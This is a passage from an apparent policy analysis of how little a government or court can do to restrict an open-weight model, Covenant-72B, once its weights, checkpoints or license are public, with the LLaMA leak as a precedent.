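A government has the least control over a model whose developer has already published the weights. The weights of Covenant-72B take up about 144 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, so someone with a 100-megabit connection could download them in a little over three hours and copy them to a portable drive. The model then runs without contacting Covenant AI, so the company cannot disable it.

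In February 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but copies kept circulating. Covenant AI would be in an even weaker position because it chose to publish its model under the Apache license. The company cannot revoke the permission that license gives users, so it could not lawfully demand that they delete their copies.

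An order could still make the model harder to find and use. A court could order the company to remove its official copy and, if it had the authority, order Hugging Face to take down the copy it hosts. People who already knew where to look would find another copy, but many others would not bother. A court could also forbid companies within its jurisdiction to offer the model as a service, which would affect businesses and casual users more than enthusiasts, who could run it themselves. A version of Covenant-72B that stored each weight in 4 bits would take about 36 gigabytes and fit on two gaming GPUs with 24 gigabytes each. The argument that users need expensive clusters is therefore much weaker for models of this size than for the largest ones.

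A court could also stop the company from training a better version, answering users' questions or releasing material it had kept back. That material might include the optimizer state, a record of recent changes to each weight that helps training resume smoothly. With a common training method, the optimizer state takes up twice as much space as the weights, and developers often leave it out when they publish a model. Someone could continue training without it, but training would usually go worse at first.

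An order to prevent a release must therefore arrive before the file is public. In the imagined 60-day run, the software published a checkpoint every day, so by day 20 anyone could have downloaded a model that had completed a third of its training. That model would be worse than the finished one but might already be useful. Pluralis, for example, ended its own 2026 run after about 39% of the planned steps. A court that halted the imagined run on day 20 could stop the company from publishing more checkpoints, but the earlier ones would already be public.
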